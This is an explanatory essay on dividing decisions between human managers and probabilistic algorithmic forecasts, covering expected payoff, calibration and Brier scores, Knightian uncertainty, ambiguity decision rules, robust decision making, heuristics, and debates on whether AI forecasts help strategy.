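# Dividing judgement between human decision-makers and probabilistic algorithmic advice under uncertainty

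## The parts of a decision made with probabilistic advice

Probabilistic advice is a forecast, score or recommendation from an algorithm, with a stated or implied probability. For example, a lender's software estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and a hospital's estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. A person or a machine must still choose whether to lend or to treat. Decision theory describes how the probability should affect that choice, and the statistics of forecasting provides ways to test whether the probability is reliable. Neither removes the need for judgement, which here means making a decision that no agreed calculation can settle, including deciding how to value the outcomes.

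### Actions, states and payoffs

Decision theorists split a choice into the actions open to a person, the states of the world that the person does not control, and the outcome of each action in each state. For example, a manager might choose between a safe option and launching a new product. The safe option pays 10 whatever happens. The launch pays 16 if demand is good and 0 if it is bad.

The expected payoff of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it. If p is the chance of good demand, the launch has an expected payoff of 16 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 16p. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff, so the manager should launch when 16p is more than the safe option's 10, which means when p is above 0.625. For example, the launch has an expected payoff of 11.2 at p = 0.7, which is better than the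 safe option, but only 9.6 at p = 0.6.

The threshold depends only on the payoffs and equals (safe − bad) / (good − bad), here 10/16, or 0.625. Suppose a failed launch would also damage the brand, so that bad demand pays −8 instead of 0. The threshold rises to 18/24, or 0.75, and the forecast of 0.7 that favoured launching now favours the safe option.

Payoffs in this calculation need not be sums of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example: a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, though a pauper would be foolish to. Theorists therefore use utilities, numbers that represent how much a person values each outcome. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to fix these numbers. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain and prefers being dry without an umbrella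 to being dry with one, and either to getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

The probability also has to account for any effect the decision has on the outcome. If launching would provoke a rival into cutting prices, the manager needs the chance of good demand given a launch, which may be lower than the chance of good demand in general.

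### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

To apply the rule, the manager needs a value for p, and may know a lot or very little about it. Suppose the firm has launched several hundred similar products in a stable market and 70% of them met good demand. This is a case of risk, which is uncertainty where people know the probabilities or can measure them. The calculation is sound, though the launch may still fail.

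Now suppose the firm has only twenty past launches to go on, and two sensible ways of picking the comparable ones give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.75. The possible outcomes are clear, but several probabilities are reasonable, a situation called ambiguity. The expected payoff of launching lies anywhere from 8.8 to 12, on both sides of 10, so the rule gives no answer. If the range were 0.65 to 0.8 instead, every value in it would favour launching, and the manager could act without knowing which was correct. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) established the term in decision theory. It described situations where reasonable people deliberately and consistently choose in ways that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

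Suppose instead that the product would create a market that does not exist yet. One adviser expects it to sell like earlier gadgets, another thinks the comparison is meaningless, and nobody is sure the list of outcomes is complete. This is deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes. (RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement about how to value the outcomes.) Leaving out an outcome can change which option is better. Suppose the chance of good demand is still 0.7, but the remaining 0.3 includes a 0.05 chance of a product recall that costs 30. The launch is then worth 11.2 − 1.5 = 9.7, which makes the safe option better.

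The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, and management authors still dispute exactly what he meant by the distinction. A machine's output of 0.7 looks the same on the screen in both cases, so the person reading it can't tell from the number alone which one applies.

### Where the machine's number comes from

The simplest source of a probability is a regression score. Suppose an analyst fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes/no outcomes, to past launches and finds that the share of test customers who reorder predicts demand. In this invented example, the score is −1.15 plus 0.04 for each test customer in a hundred who reorders. If 50 reorder, the score is 0.85, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a probability of 0.70. Larger machine-learning models use far more inputs in more complicated ways, but many also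 produce a probability.

Sometimes the software recommends an action without showing a probability. If it applies the expected-payoff rule using the manager's payoffs, a recommendation to launch implies a probability above 0.625. If its builders used other payoffs, the manager cannot work out the probability from the recommendation.

Language models have added another way to obtain a probability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that confidence in machine learning used to mean a figure that engineers extracted from a predictive model, whereas a language model can write "80%" as part of its answer. Engineers can also read off the probability that the model assigns internally to the words of an answer, and the two figures can differ. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that disagree about which figure is better, and adds that the result can depend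 on how researchers measure the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

The written percentage needs particular care because it is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on human writing teaches a language model how people talk when they feel sure, not how often they are right when they feel that way. That is a position paper, but some measurements are consistent with its argument. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three fairly small open models and found that fewer than 5% carried a stated confidence below 0.5, and that even the wrong answers clustered at high values.

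### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster, human or machine, is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Checking this requires many past forecasts, grouped by stated probability, so that each group's probability can be compared with how often the events occurred. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

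Calibration matters because it lets a decision-maker treat a predicted probability as the true one. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that gives 0.4 when the true probability is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. A manager who trusts the 0.6 picks the safe option and gets 10, when launching would have brought 12.8 on average. The error at 0.4 doesn't change the decision, since 0.4 and 0.2 are both below the launch threshold of 0.625.

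With enough past cases, the manager could learn how stated confidence translates into actual accuracy and adjust for it. Software can also do this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the tested models' raw stated confidence had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27, and a correction fitted on a separate set of questions reduced these to between 0.005 and 0.032. The correction relies on new cases resembling the old ones, an assumption that is reasonable under risk but doubtful under deep uncertainty.

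The Brier score, a broader measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to report something other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = q, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 to look decisive expects a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

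A calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. Suppose a manager is considering ten launches, six of which would meet good demand. Those six include four of the five launches that look promising and two of the five that look doubtful. Four forecasters advise on all ten, and the manager launches whenever the forecast exceeds 0.625.

| Forecaster | Promising five | Doubtful five | Calibrated? | Brier score | Average payoff |
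|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.240 | 10.0 |
| Sorter | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes | 0.200 | 11.4 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.25 | no | 0.223 | 11.4 |
| Timid | 0.60 | 0.50 | no | 0.225 | 10.0 |

The base-rate forecaster gives the overall frequency, 60%, every time. Exactly 60% of those launches succeed, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecast is always below the manager's threshold, so the manager picks the safe option all ten times and might as well have had no advice. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that such a forecaster may be perfectly calibrated and still useless for fitting actions to circumstances. The sorter is also calibrated, but it separates good prospects from bad ones, which is worth 1.4 per decision.

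Statisticians show this difference by splitting the Brier score into miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for how evenly the outcomes divide. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the forecaster's groups differ from the overall rate. The last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for everyone in the table. The sorter has a resolution of 0.04 and no miscalibration, so its score is 0.20. The overconfident forecaster has the same resolution but a miscalibration of 0.0225 from exaggerating, so its score is 0.2225.

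The overconfident forecaster still earns the manager as much as the sorter does, because both of its figures fall on the correct side of 0.625. The timid forecaster has almost the same Brier score but earns the manager nothing extra. So the Brier score does not determine how much advice is worth to someone with particular payoffs. With a threshold of 0.9, the overconfident forecaster's 0.95 would have led to launches that should not happen. In some cases, though, one predictor is at least as good as another for everyone. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a rain predictor that is slightly miscalibrated but almost always right, and shows that acting on it never gives a lower average payoff than acting on the calibrated base rate, whatever the payoffs.

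Brier knew that matching frequencies was not enough. He called a good match "not sufficient" to show how useful forecasts are, and thought the most useful ones were generally those near 0 or 1. His own illustration has ten rain forecasts scoring 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (He added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs to 2, and his figures need halving to compare with modern ones.)

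A Brier score, where lower is better, means little without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on resolved prediction-market questions. On questions that closed after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only modestly better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast of the overall "yes" rate. The smallest model, at 0.234, did worse than the constant. The baseline has a slight advantage, since nobody knows the final rate in advance, and the models were older ones that saw only the question and could not search for news. Systems that search and combine several models are much stronger. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional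 forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them.

### Four arrangements

A firm with such a forecaster can divide the decision in several ways. The manager can decide alone without seeing the forecast, or see it and then decide. Software can also decide the clearer cases and pass the rest to the manager, for example by approving launches above 0.9 and rejecting those below 0.3, a rule known as deferral. Or the software can decide every case, launching whenever the forecast exceeds 0.625. People are still involved even then, because someone chose the payoffs that determine this threshold.

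These arrangements can give different results with the same forecasts. A manager who sees the sorter's figures and follows them gains 11.4 on average. Refusing to launch a promising product costs 2.8 on average, and launching a doubtful one costs 3.6, unless the manager knows something that the sorter does not. In that case, overruling the forecast may give a better result than either the manager or the sorter would achieve alone, which researchers call synergy. Merely improving on the manager alone is called augmentation.

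Suppose the tool gives a 0.7 chance of good demand, the manager launches, and demand turns out bad. The failure does not show that anyone made a mistake, since a launch with a true 0.7 chance of success fails three times in ten. To find out, one would have to check which past launches the 0.7 came from and whether it allowed for a recall or a new rival. One would also have to ask whether the manager, the software, or some combination of the two should have been deciding this case. Whoever decided, the firm is short of the 10 it could have had, and its owners may want to know who is accountable for that.

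## Judgement and choice when probabilities are missing or disputed

A manager can apply the launch threshold of 0.625 only with a usable forecast. For many of a firm's largest decisions, people have no probability, or have several and no agreed way to choose among them. Economists have argued for a century about what a sensible person does in that position, and much of the argument goes back to Frank Knight.

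### Knight on uncertainty and profit

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. People can work out the chance of a six from the shape of a fair die, without throwing it. They can find the chance of a house fire only by counting fires among similar buildings. The third way is to estimate the probability when there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can make calculations about costs and sales, but there are too few similar expansions to count.

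Counting how often a loss occurs lets a firm treat it as a predictable cost. Champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as an expense, like wages. Similarly, a firm that could make a hundred independent launches, each with a true 0.7 chance of good demand, would expect to earn 1,120 in total, and the result would typically vary by only about 73 either way. Firms with too few cases of their own can pool them through insurance. In Knight's theory, measurable risk is not a source of profit because competitors can all do the same arithmetic.

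Where nobody can measure the uncertainty, somebody has to act on an opinion. In Knight's account this is the entrepreneur, who promises workers and suppliers a fixed payment and keeps whatever remains. That remainder is profit, and it can be negative. It exists because nobody could foresee it. If everyone had known that a venture would pay so well, competition for the labour and materials would have used up the gain in advance. Knight also held that in a free society the person who controls such a decision must bear its results. (Later writers separate the owner's original judgement from the derived judgement of employees who decide on the owner's behalf.)

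A decision can be unique and still insurable. Knight pointed out that underwriters at Lloyd's would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, because the underwriters' good and bad guesses tended to cancel out over many odd contracts. Insuring a manager's launch decisions is harder because the insurer would be covering the manager's own judgement. An outsider can't inspect that judgement, an insured manager has less reason to be careful, and a career is too short to produce much of a record. A large company can pool some of these decisions internally, which Knight thought was one reason companies had grown so large.

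Knight's critics doubted that his third category was separate. Rindova and Courtney (2020), in *To Shape or Adapt*, credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with the most influential objection. Arrow argued in 1951 that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something. On that view, the manufacturer does have a probability. Knight partly supported this argument by accepting that a person facing a single case treats their confidence in an opinion much like any other odds. Rindova and Courtney reply that Arrow's decision-maker already has a list of options and outcomes, whereas Knight's must first form a picture of what could happen.

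Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, examined Knight's letters and student notes. They conclude that by uncertainty Knight meant a future that is still open, seen by people who know only part of the present and act on their beliefs about it, and that "unmeasurable" was only a label for the category. If they are right, collecting more data would never remove all of the uncertainty. But Knight allowed for degrees of uncertainty, and wrote that no real decision is entirely without comparisons.

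### Adapting to uncertainty or shaping it

Management researchers Rindova and Courtney describe two ways a firm can respond to this kind of uncertainty. One is to adapt. A firm that adapts treats its lack of knowledge as the obstacle, so it runs experiments, spreads small investments over several possibilities and commits later. Their example is Ford, which faced electric cars, self-driving and ride sharing all at once. Ford built a model of how vehicle and fuel technologies might interact, ran inexpensive trials of new transport services, and kept several types of engine in production.

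A trial can be clearly worthwhile even when the probabilities are unclear. Suppose the manager's advisers put the chance of good demand, p, anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. A regional trial costing 1 would reveal whether demand is good. The manager would then launch if it is and take the safe option if it isn't. The expected payoff is 16p + 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 + 6p. This is better than the safe option whenever p is above about 0.17, and better than launching immediately whenever p is below 0.9. The advisers' whole range lies between those values, so they can agree on the trial even if they disagree about p.

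A firm that shapes its market tries to change the probability. Rindova and Courtney's example is Tesla, which published its long-term plan in 2006, before its first car was in production. It later built battery factories and a charging network, and opened its patents to rivals. When it invited deposits for its cheaper Model 3, it received 375,000 orders in a month, which changed the industry's beliefs about demand for electric cars. For such a firm, the probability depends partly on how much it spends and whom it persuades, so a forecast based on past launches may estimate the wrong probability.

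Tesla is an example chosen after it had succeeded, and big bets that fail are easier to forget. Rindova and Courtney also mention the air taxi industry, which never took shape even though some of its founders wanted to change the world too. Their paper explains how the two approaches differ, but it can't show how often shaping works.

Trials are not always possible, either. Foss (2024), in *How Is Strategy Useful in a World of Knightian Uncertainty?*, draws on the economist G.L.S. Shackle's idea that some decisions can be made only once and change the conditions in which the firm made them. Procter & Gamble could try several prices for its Olay skin products to find the best one. Thomas Edison could test whether a light bulb kept burning, but he could not test whether the public would pay for electric light without building a supply system and persuading people to use it. By then he would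 already have made the decision and changed the city he was making forecasts about.

Foss gives two reasons why experiments may not settle a decision. The experiment may cost nearly as much as the project, and the parts of a plan may depend on one another, so that testing them separately doesn't test the whole. Suppose a launch depends on five independent assumptions. Trials have confirmed three, and the other two each have a 0.6 to 0.9 chance of being true. The chance that the whole plan holds is between 0.36 and 0.81, a range that still includes 0.625. Foss concludes that strategists work from theories about how a venture will create value, and admits that researchers have no strong criteria for telling a good theory from a bad one in advance.

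### Ellsberg's urn and rules for a range of probabilities

Decision theorists have mostly dealt with the narrower problem of ambiguity, where at least the outcomes are known. Foss notes that this has become the dominant meaning of Knightian uncertainty in formal work. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper gave the problem its best-known example. (John Maynard Keynes had published a version in 1921, the same year as Knight's book.)

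Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, but you aren't told the mixture in the second. You name a colour and win a prize if you draw it. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, which suggests they think the chance of red in the second urn is below 0.5. But they would also rather bet on black from the first urn, which suggests they think the chance of black in the second is below 0.5 too. The two chances must add up to 1, so no single probability explains both choices.

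Those choices break the axioms behind Leonard Savage's standard justification for maximising expected utility with personal probabilities. Savage distinguished "small worlds", where a person can list every state and consequence, from large ones, and according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), he thought it ridiculous to apply his theory outside the small ones. But Ellsberg's urn is a small world, which is why the example troubled theorists so much.

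In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, maxmin expected payoff, that fits the urn choices. A person calculates the lowest expected payoff of each action over the whole range of probabilities, then takes the action for which this payoff is highest. If the second urn could have anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, the lowest chance of winning a bet on either colour is 0.4, so the first urn is better both times. In the manager's case p lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so the lowest expected payoff of the launch is 16 × 0.5 = 8. The safe option always pays 10, so the manager chooses it.

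The rule is cautious and ignores the upper end of the range. If the advisers changed their range to between 0.5 and 0.99, the manager would still choose the safe option. A single pessimistic adviser can therefore settle the decision by lowering the bottom figure. The rule makes most sense when something might be working against the decision-maker. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a version of it in software that repeatedly chooses between two gambles. The first pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process resets both probabilities every round. The program sticks with the second gamble even if the first has been winning more often, because past wins don't help predict the next round. In business, a rival may be hostile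 in this sense, but customers rarely are.

Under minimax regret, the manager chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret at a given probability is the gap between the best available expected payoff and the expected payoff of the action taken. For the safe option, which has a payoff of 10, regret is largest at p = 0.8, where launching has an expected payoff of 12.8, so the regret is 2.8. For launching, regret is largest at p = 0.5, where its expected payoff is 8, so the regret is 2. The manager therefore launches.

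A drawback is that an option nobody takes can change the result. Suppose the firm could also promote a budget product, which pays 16 if demand for the new product is bad and 8 if it is good. Its expected payoff is 12 at p = 0.5 and 9.6 at p = 0.8. The best expected payoff at p = 0.5 is now 12, so the launch has a regret of 4 there. The safe option's largest regret is still 2.8 and the budget product's is 3.2, so the manager should now choose the safe option. It seems odd that the firm should give up the launch because of a budget product it won't promote.

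In the 1980s, Truman Bewley developed a reading of Knight in which people can leave options unranked. Under his rule, a person moves to a new action only if it has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range. Launching has an expected payoff of 8 to 12.8, which is better than 10 at some probabilities and worse at others, so the manager keeps the status quo. This explains why firms often wait under ambiguity. It also means that two firms with identical information can act differently, because a firm that hasn't launched stays out, while one that has launched stays in even if it could withdraw for a sure 10. Without a status quo, the rule doesn't determine a choice.

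| Rule | Safe option | Launch | Result for p from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability, the midpoint 0.65 | 10 | 10.4 | Launch |
| Maxmin expected payoff | worst case 10 | worst case 8 | Stay safe |
| Minimax regret | largest regret 2.8 | largest regret 2 | Launch |
| Bewley's rule | always 10 | 8 to 12.8 | Keep the status quo |

These rules can disagree only when the range includes 0.625, and then the manager has to decide how much caution the firm wants and how wide the range should be. Foss argues more generally that people can adopt a rule for choosing rules, and another rule for choosing that one, but eventually somebody has to use judgement.

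### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, starts with a plan rather than a range of probabilities. Analysts look for the futures in which the plan fails, and then improve it. They consider how likely those futures are only near the end, when it is clear which probabilities affect the choice.

The manager would begin by listing the actions available, the things nobody can predict, and what counts as failure. Say that the unknowns are whether demand is good, whether a fault forces a recall that leaves the firm with a loss of 30, and whether a rival cuts prices, which would lower any launch payoff by 5. Failure means doing worse than the safe option's 10. Three yes-or-no questions give eight futures. (Real studies use computer models with many more variables and may run thousands of futures.)

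Analysts next work out how the plan performs in each future. Launching immediately pays 16 if demand is good and nothing else goes wrong, and 11 if the rival also cuts prices. It fails in the other six. They then look for a short description of the failures, which here is "bad demand or a recall". A price cut alone never causes failure, so the manager can stop arguing about the rival and concentrate on the product and its customers.

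The manager then revises the plan by adding a regional trial that costs 1 and would expose both problems. The revised plan would pay 15 in the best future, 10 if the rival cuts prices, and 9 in all the others, where the firm falls back on the safe option. Skipping the trial saves 1 if neither problem occurs and loses at least 9 if there is bad demand or a recall. Launching immediately would therefore be better only if the chance of avoiding both problems were above 0.9, which none of the advisers believes. The manager then looks for ways the revised plan might fail, such as a rival copying the product during the trial.

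Testing options against many possible futures lets people with different forecasts agree on an action, and it gives them a reason to invent better options instead of only ranking existing ones. It is limited by the initial list of options. If nobody had thought of a recall, testing more futures would not have revealed one. Defining failure is also a value judgement, since a firm that could not survive a loss of 30 should define it differently from one that could.

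### Simple rules of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people facing uncertainty often do better with a simple rule, or heuristic, than with a complicated calculation. He claims that ignoring information can make a prediction more accurate, whereas the usual explanation for simple rules is that they save effort but lose some accuracy.

A broad average can be a better estimate than a more specific record because average squared error comes from both bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and variance, which is the effect of chance in a limited sample. Suppose a firm knows from hundreds of launches that 60% of its products succeed. Its garden tools truly succeed 66% of the time, but it doesn't know that. Using 60% for garden tools gives a squared error of 0.06², or 0.0036. The garden tools' own success rate is an unbiased estimate, but with only 20 past launches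 its expected squared error is 0.66 × 0.34 / 20, or about 0.011. The 60% figure is the better estimate until the firm has launched more than about 62 garden tools.

In a 2009 paper, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with the rule of splitting money equally among the available assets, and found that none of the models was consistently better on new data. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim reported a similar result in 2008 for identifying customers who have stopped buying. At a clothing retailer, the managers' rule of classing anyone who had not bought for nine months as inactive classified 83% of customers correctly, against 75% for a standard statistical model.

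These results support simple rules where data are scarce and the world is fairly stable. They don't show that simple rules work where the future is unlike the past, because the rule's 60% would be as out of date as any other figure. A statistician could probably do better than either a crude rule or an elaborate model by giving the garden-tool record a small weight and the overall rate a large one. Gigerenzer himself argues that whether a heuristic is good depends on the environment, so somebody still has to recognise which environment they are in.

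*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It predicts that making a model write out more reasoning steps will lower its accuracy when the uncertainty is about how reliable the model's starting beliefs are, but not with other kinds of uncertainty.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

Experienced managers may feel that they don't need any of these rules because they can tell a good launch when they see one. Sometimes people can, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out to explain when. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were excellent.

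Klein's team interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, expecting them to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognised the situation from more than a decade of experience, imagined carrying out the plan, and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could also spot dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

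As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his team's assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians, probably because people, unlike formulas, judge the same evidence differently on different days.

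Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. The environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where luck matters but good play reliably improves a player's chances. A person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is sound. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the second condition depends on the first, because feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

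Strategic decisions mostly fail these tests. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes strategic judgement as having delayed feedback and no objectively correct answer at the time of choosing. Even a manager who gets clear results has few to learn from. Launching two products a year gives only 20 results after ten years. Over those 20 launches, a manager whose choices succeed 70% of the time can expect 14 successes, against 12 for one whose choices succeed 60% of the time. Luck typically moves either number by about two, so it is hard to tell the two managers apart from their records. Managers also never find out how the products they rejected would have sold.

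Kahneman and Klein disagree about what follows from this. In the McKinsey interview *Strategic Decisions: When Can You Trust Your Gut?*, Klein says that entering a market or buying a company doesn't meet the test, but has enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then examine them. Kahneman is more wary, particularly of unique problems. He points out that a leader can feel strongly about a product without considering whether a competitor is already ahead, and that firms tend to promote people whose risks happened to turn out well. Kahneman's view seems safer for a launch into a market that doesn't exist yet, because Klein's experts learned from many similar cases and this manager has none.

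Kahneman and Klein agree on one remedy, Klein's "premortem". Before a project begins, everyone imagines that it has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman also suggests that people write down their conclusions before a meeting, so that the first speaker doesn't influence everyone else. Neither technique supplies a probability, but a premortem might add a recall to the list of outcomes, and separate written estimates would show the manager how wide the range of reasonable probabilities is.

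Researchers dispute whether AI can reduce Knightian uncertainty, but doubts about a forecast are not evidence for a manager's hunch. If a market is so new that software has no comparable cases to learn from, the manager has none either. A manager who overrules a forecast of 0.7 because the market is new needs another reason to prefer their own figure, such as knowing about a rival's plans that the forecast left out.

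## Whether a machine's probabilities hold under deep uncertainty

A forecast of 0.7 is useful to a manager only if it is reliable for that market. Under deep uncertainty, there may be no similar launches for software to learn from or for the firm to check forecasts against. Management scholars disagree about how far advances in AI can help. Since late 2025, researchers have run several tests comparing AI and human forecasts of events that had not yet happened.

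### Which uncertainty AI can reduce

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, ask whether AI's growing power to predict helps entrepreneurs with Knightian uncertainty. They divide this uncertainty into four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. After examining how established and newer types of AI cope with these problems, they conclude that AI runs into "computational irreducibility" in some areas, which limits its use to entrepreneurs. (The physicist Stephen Wolfram uses that term for processes with no shortcut, where the only way to learn the result is to let the process run.)

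On a natural reading of the terms, the manager's launch can illustrate how the problems differ. The manager may not know about a rival's patent or complaints about a similar product, and software that reads more than a person can will reduce that ignorance. Indeterminism is harder because a regulator may not yet have decided whether to allow the product, though a forecaster can still estimate what it will decide. Novelty arises if customers find a use for the product that nobody had imagined.

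Recursion means that competitors react to one another. Suppose the chance of good demand is 0.8, but a rival is considering the same launch, and if both firms launch, good demand pays each of them 8 instead of 16. The launch is worth 12.8 to the manager if the rival stays out and 6.4 if the rival launches too, so launching is better than the safe option only if the chance that the rival launches is below about 0.44. The rival is making the same calculation about the manager. If both firms use the same software and it recommends launching, both do worse than the safe option. If it recommends staying out, each misses a chance to earn 12.8. The only advice that remains correct when both follow it is to launch with a probability of about 0.44. Each firm then earns an average of 10, the same as the safe option, so an accurate forecast of demand is worth nothing extra to either.

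Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, replied in the same journal, the *Academy of Management Review*, that AI gives scholars reason to reconsider the concept itself. How much they need to reconsider depends on the definition. If Knightian uncertainty means that nobody can put a reliable number on an event, better forecasting methods reduce it. But Townsend and colleagues, after studying Knight's book and his other writings, take him to mean that the future is still open. On that definition, Knightian uncertainty remains even when an undecided event has a reliable probability, as tomorrow's coin toss does. For a manager, it matters whether forecasts of a particular kind of event turn out to be reliable, and people can test that.

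### Beliefs that go beyond the evidence

A different objection is that forecasts based on data miss the most valuable ideas. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that a language model learns statistical patterns in text people have already written, so its answers roughly reflect what people already know. They see a similar limit in the standard account of rational belief, under which people should believe things only as strongly as the evidence supports. But new knowledge often begins with someone who believes something more strongly than that. That person has a theory about why something should work and uses it to design an experiment, which produces new data. A system that keeps its beliefs in line with existing data would never have run the experiment.

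Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Anyone who weighed this evidence and gave extra weight to the experts would have put the chance of powered flight close to zero.

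Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unpopular belief turned out to be right. Many other people have held beliefs against the evidence and been wrong, and in 1902 it would have been hard to tell them apart from the Wrights. Trying something that will probably fail can also be sensible. A trial that costs 0.2 and has a 2% chance of opening up a market worth 16 has an expected gain of 0.12, so an inventor can accept the low forecast and still go ahead.

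The argument is stronger on which data to look at. LeConte's figures for birds were accurate, but weight was the wrong thing to measure, and a forecaster could not have learned from the figures to study the shape of wings instead. Similarly, a forecast from past launches may be well calibrated and still leave out the feature that would make a new kind of product succeed.

Felin restated the argument in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, a printed debate among strategy scholars. He imagines a language model trained on all the scientific writing up to 1633, which would have labelled Galileo's view of the solar system wrong. He also cites Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools. They became better at spotting companies like those that had succeeded before, but less likely to back the unusual ones that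 became rare, very large successes. The study is a more direct warning to managers than the Galileo example, but it covers predictive analytics used by investors, so it doesn't establish that every current language model has the same weakness.

Felipe Csaszar replied that people also learn only from the past. A computer can search through millions of combinations of product and market, and it need not think as people do, just as aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Karim Lakhani added that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research, and that most innovation combines existing ideas. He thinks computers should be compared with human experts, who make many mistakes. In one study at his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities.

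Part of Felin and Holweg's case is now out of date. They wrote in 2024 that a language model could not generate new knowledge or solve new problems. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville points out that models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, and gives this as a reason for changing his mind about AI forecasting. But a theory about a market that doesn't exist yet, unlike a mathematical proof, is hard to check without trying to create the market. Csaszar treats this as the main obstacle. AI improves when it gets a clear signal of success, as it does in chess, and he wants researchers to build similar tests for strategy, such as predicting the results of product launches.

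### Help with the steps before a choice

AI could also be useful without supplying a reliable probability. Weiser and von Krogh (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, start from the limits on how much information people can handle and examine how AI could loosen them at each step of a decision. AI can scan the firm's surroundings to help set the agenda, supply context that helps people formulate the problem, combine ideas to suggest alternatives, and model scenarios to help people select an option.

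In the manager's case, software might find that customers are complaining about repairs, a sign that the firm's problem is reliability and not a lack of new products. It might then suggest leasing the product instead of selling it, and work out how each plan would do if a rival cut prices. This fits well with robust decision making, which also needs many possible futures before it needs their probabilities. The manager loses little by rejecting a poor suggestion, so the suggestions don't have to be right most of the time.

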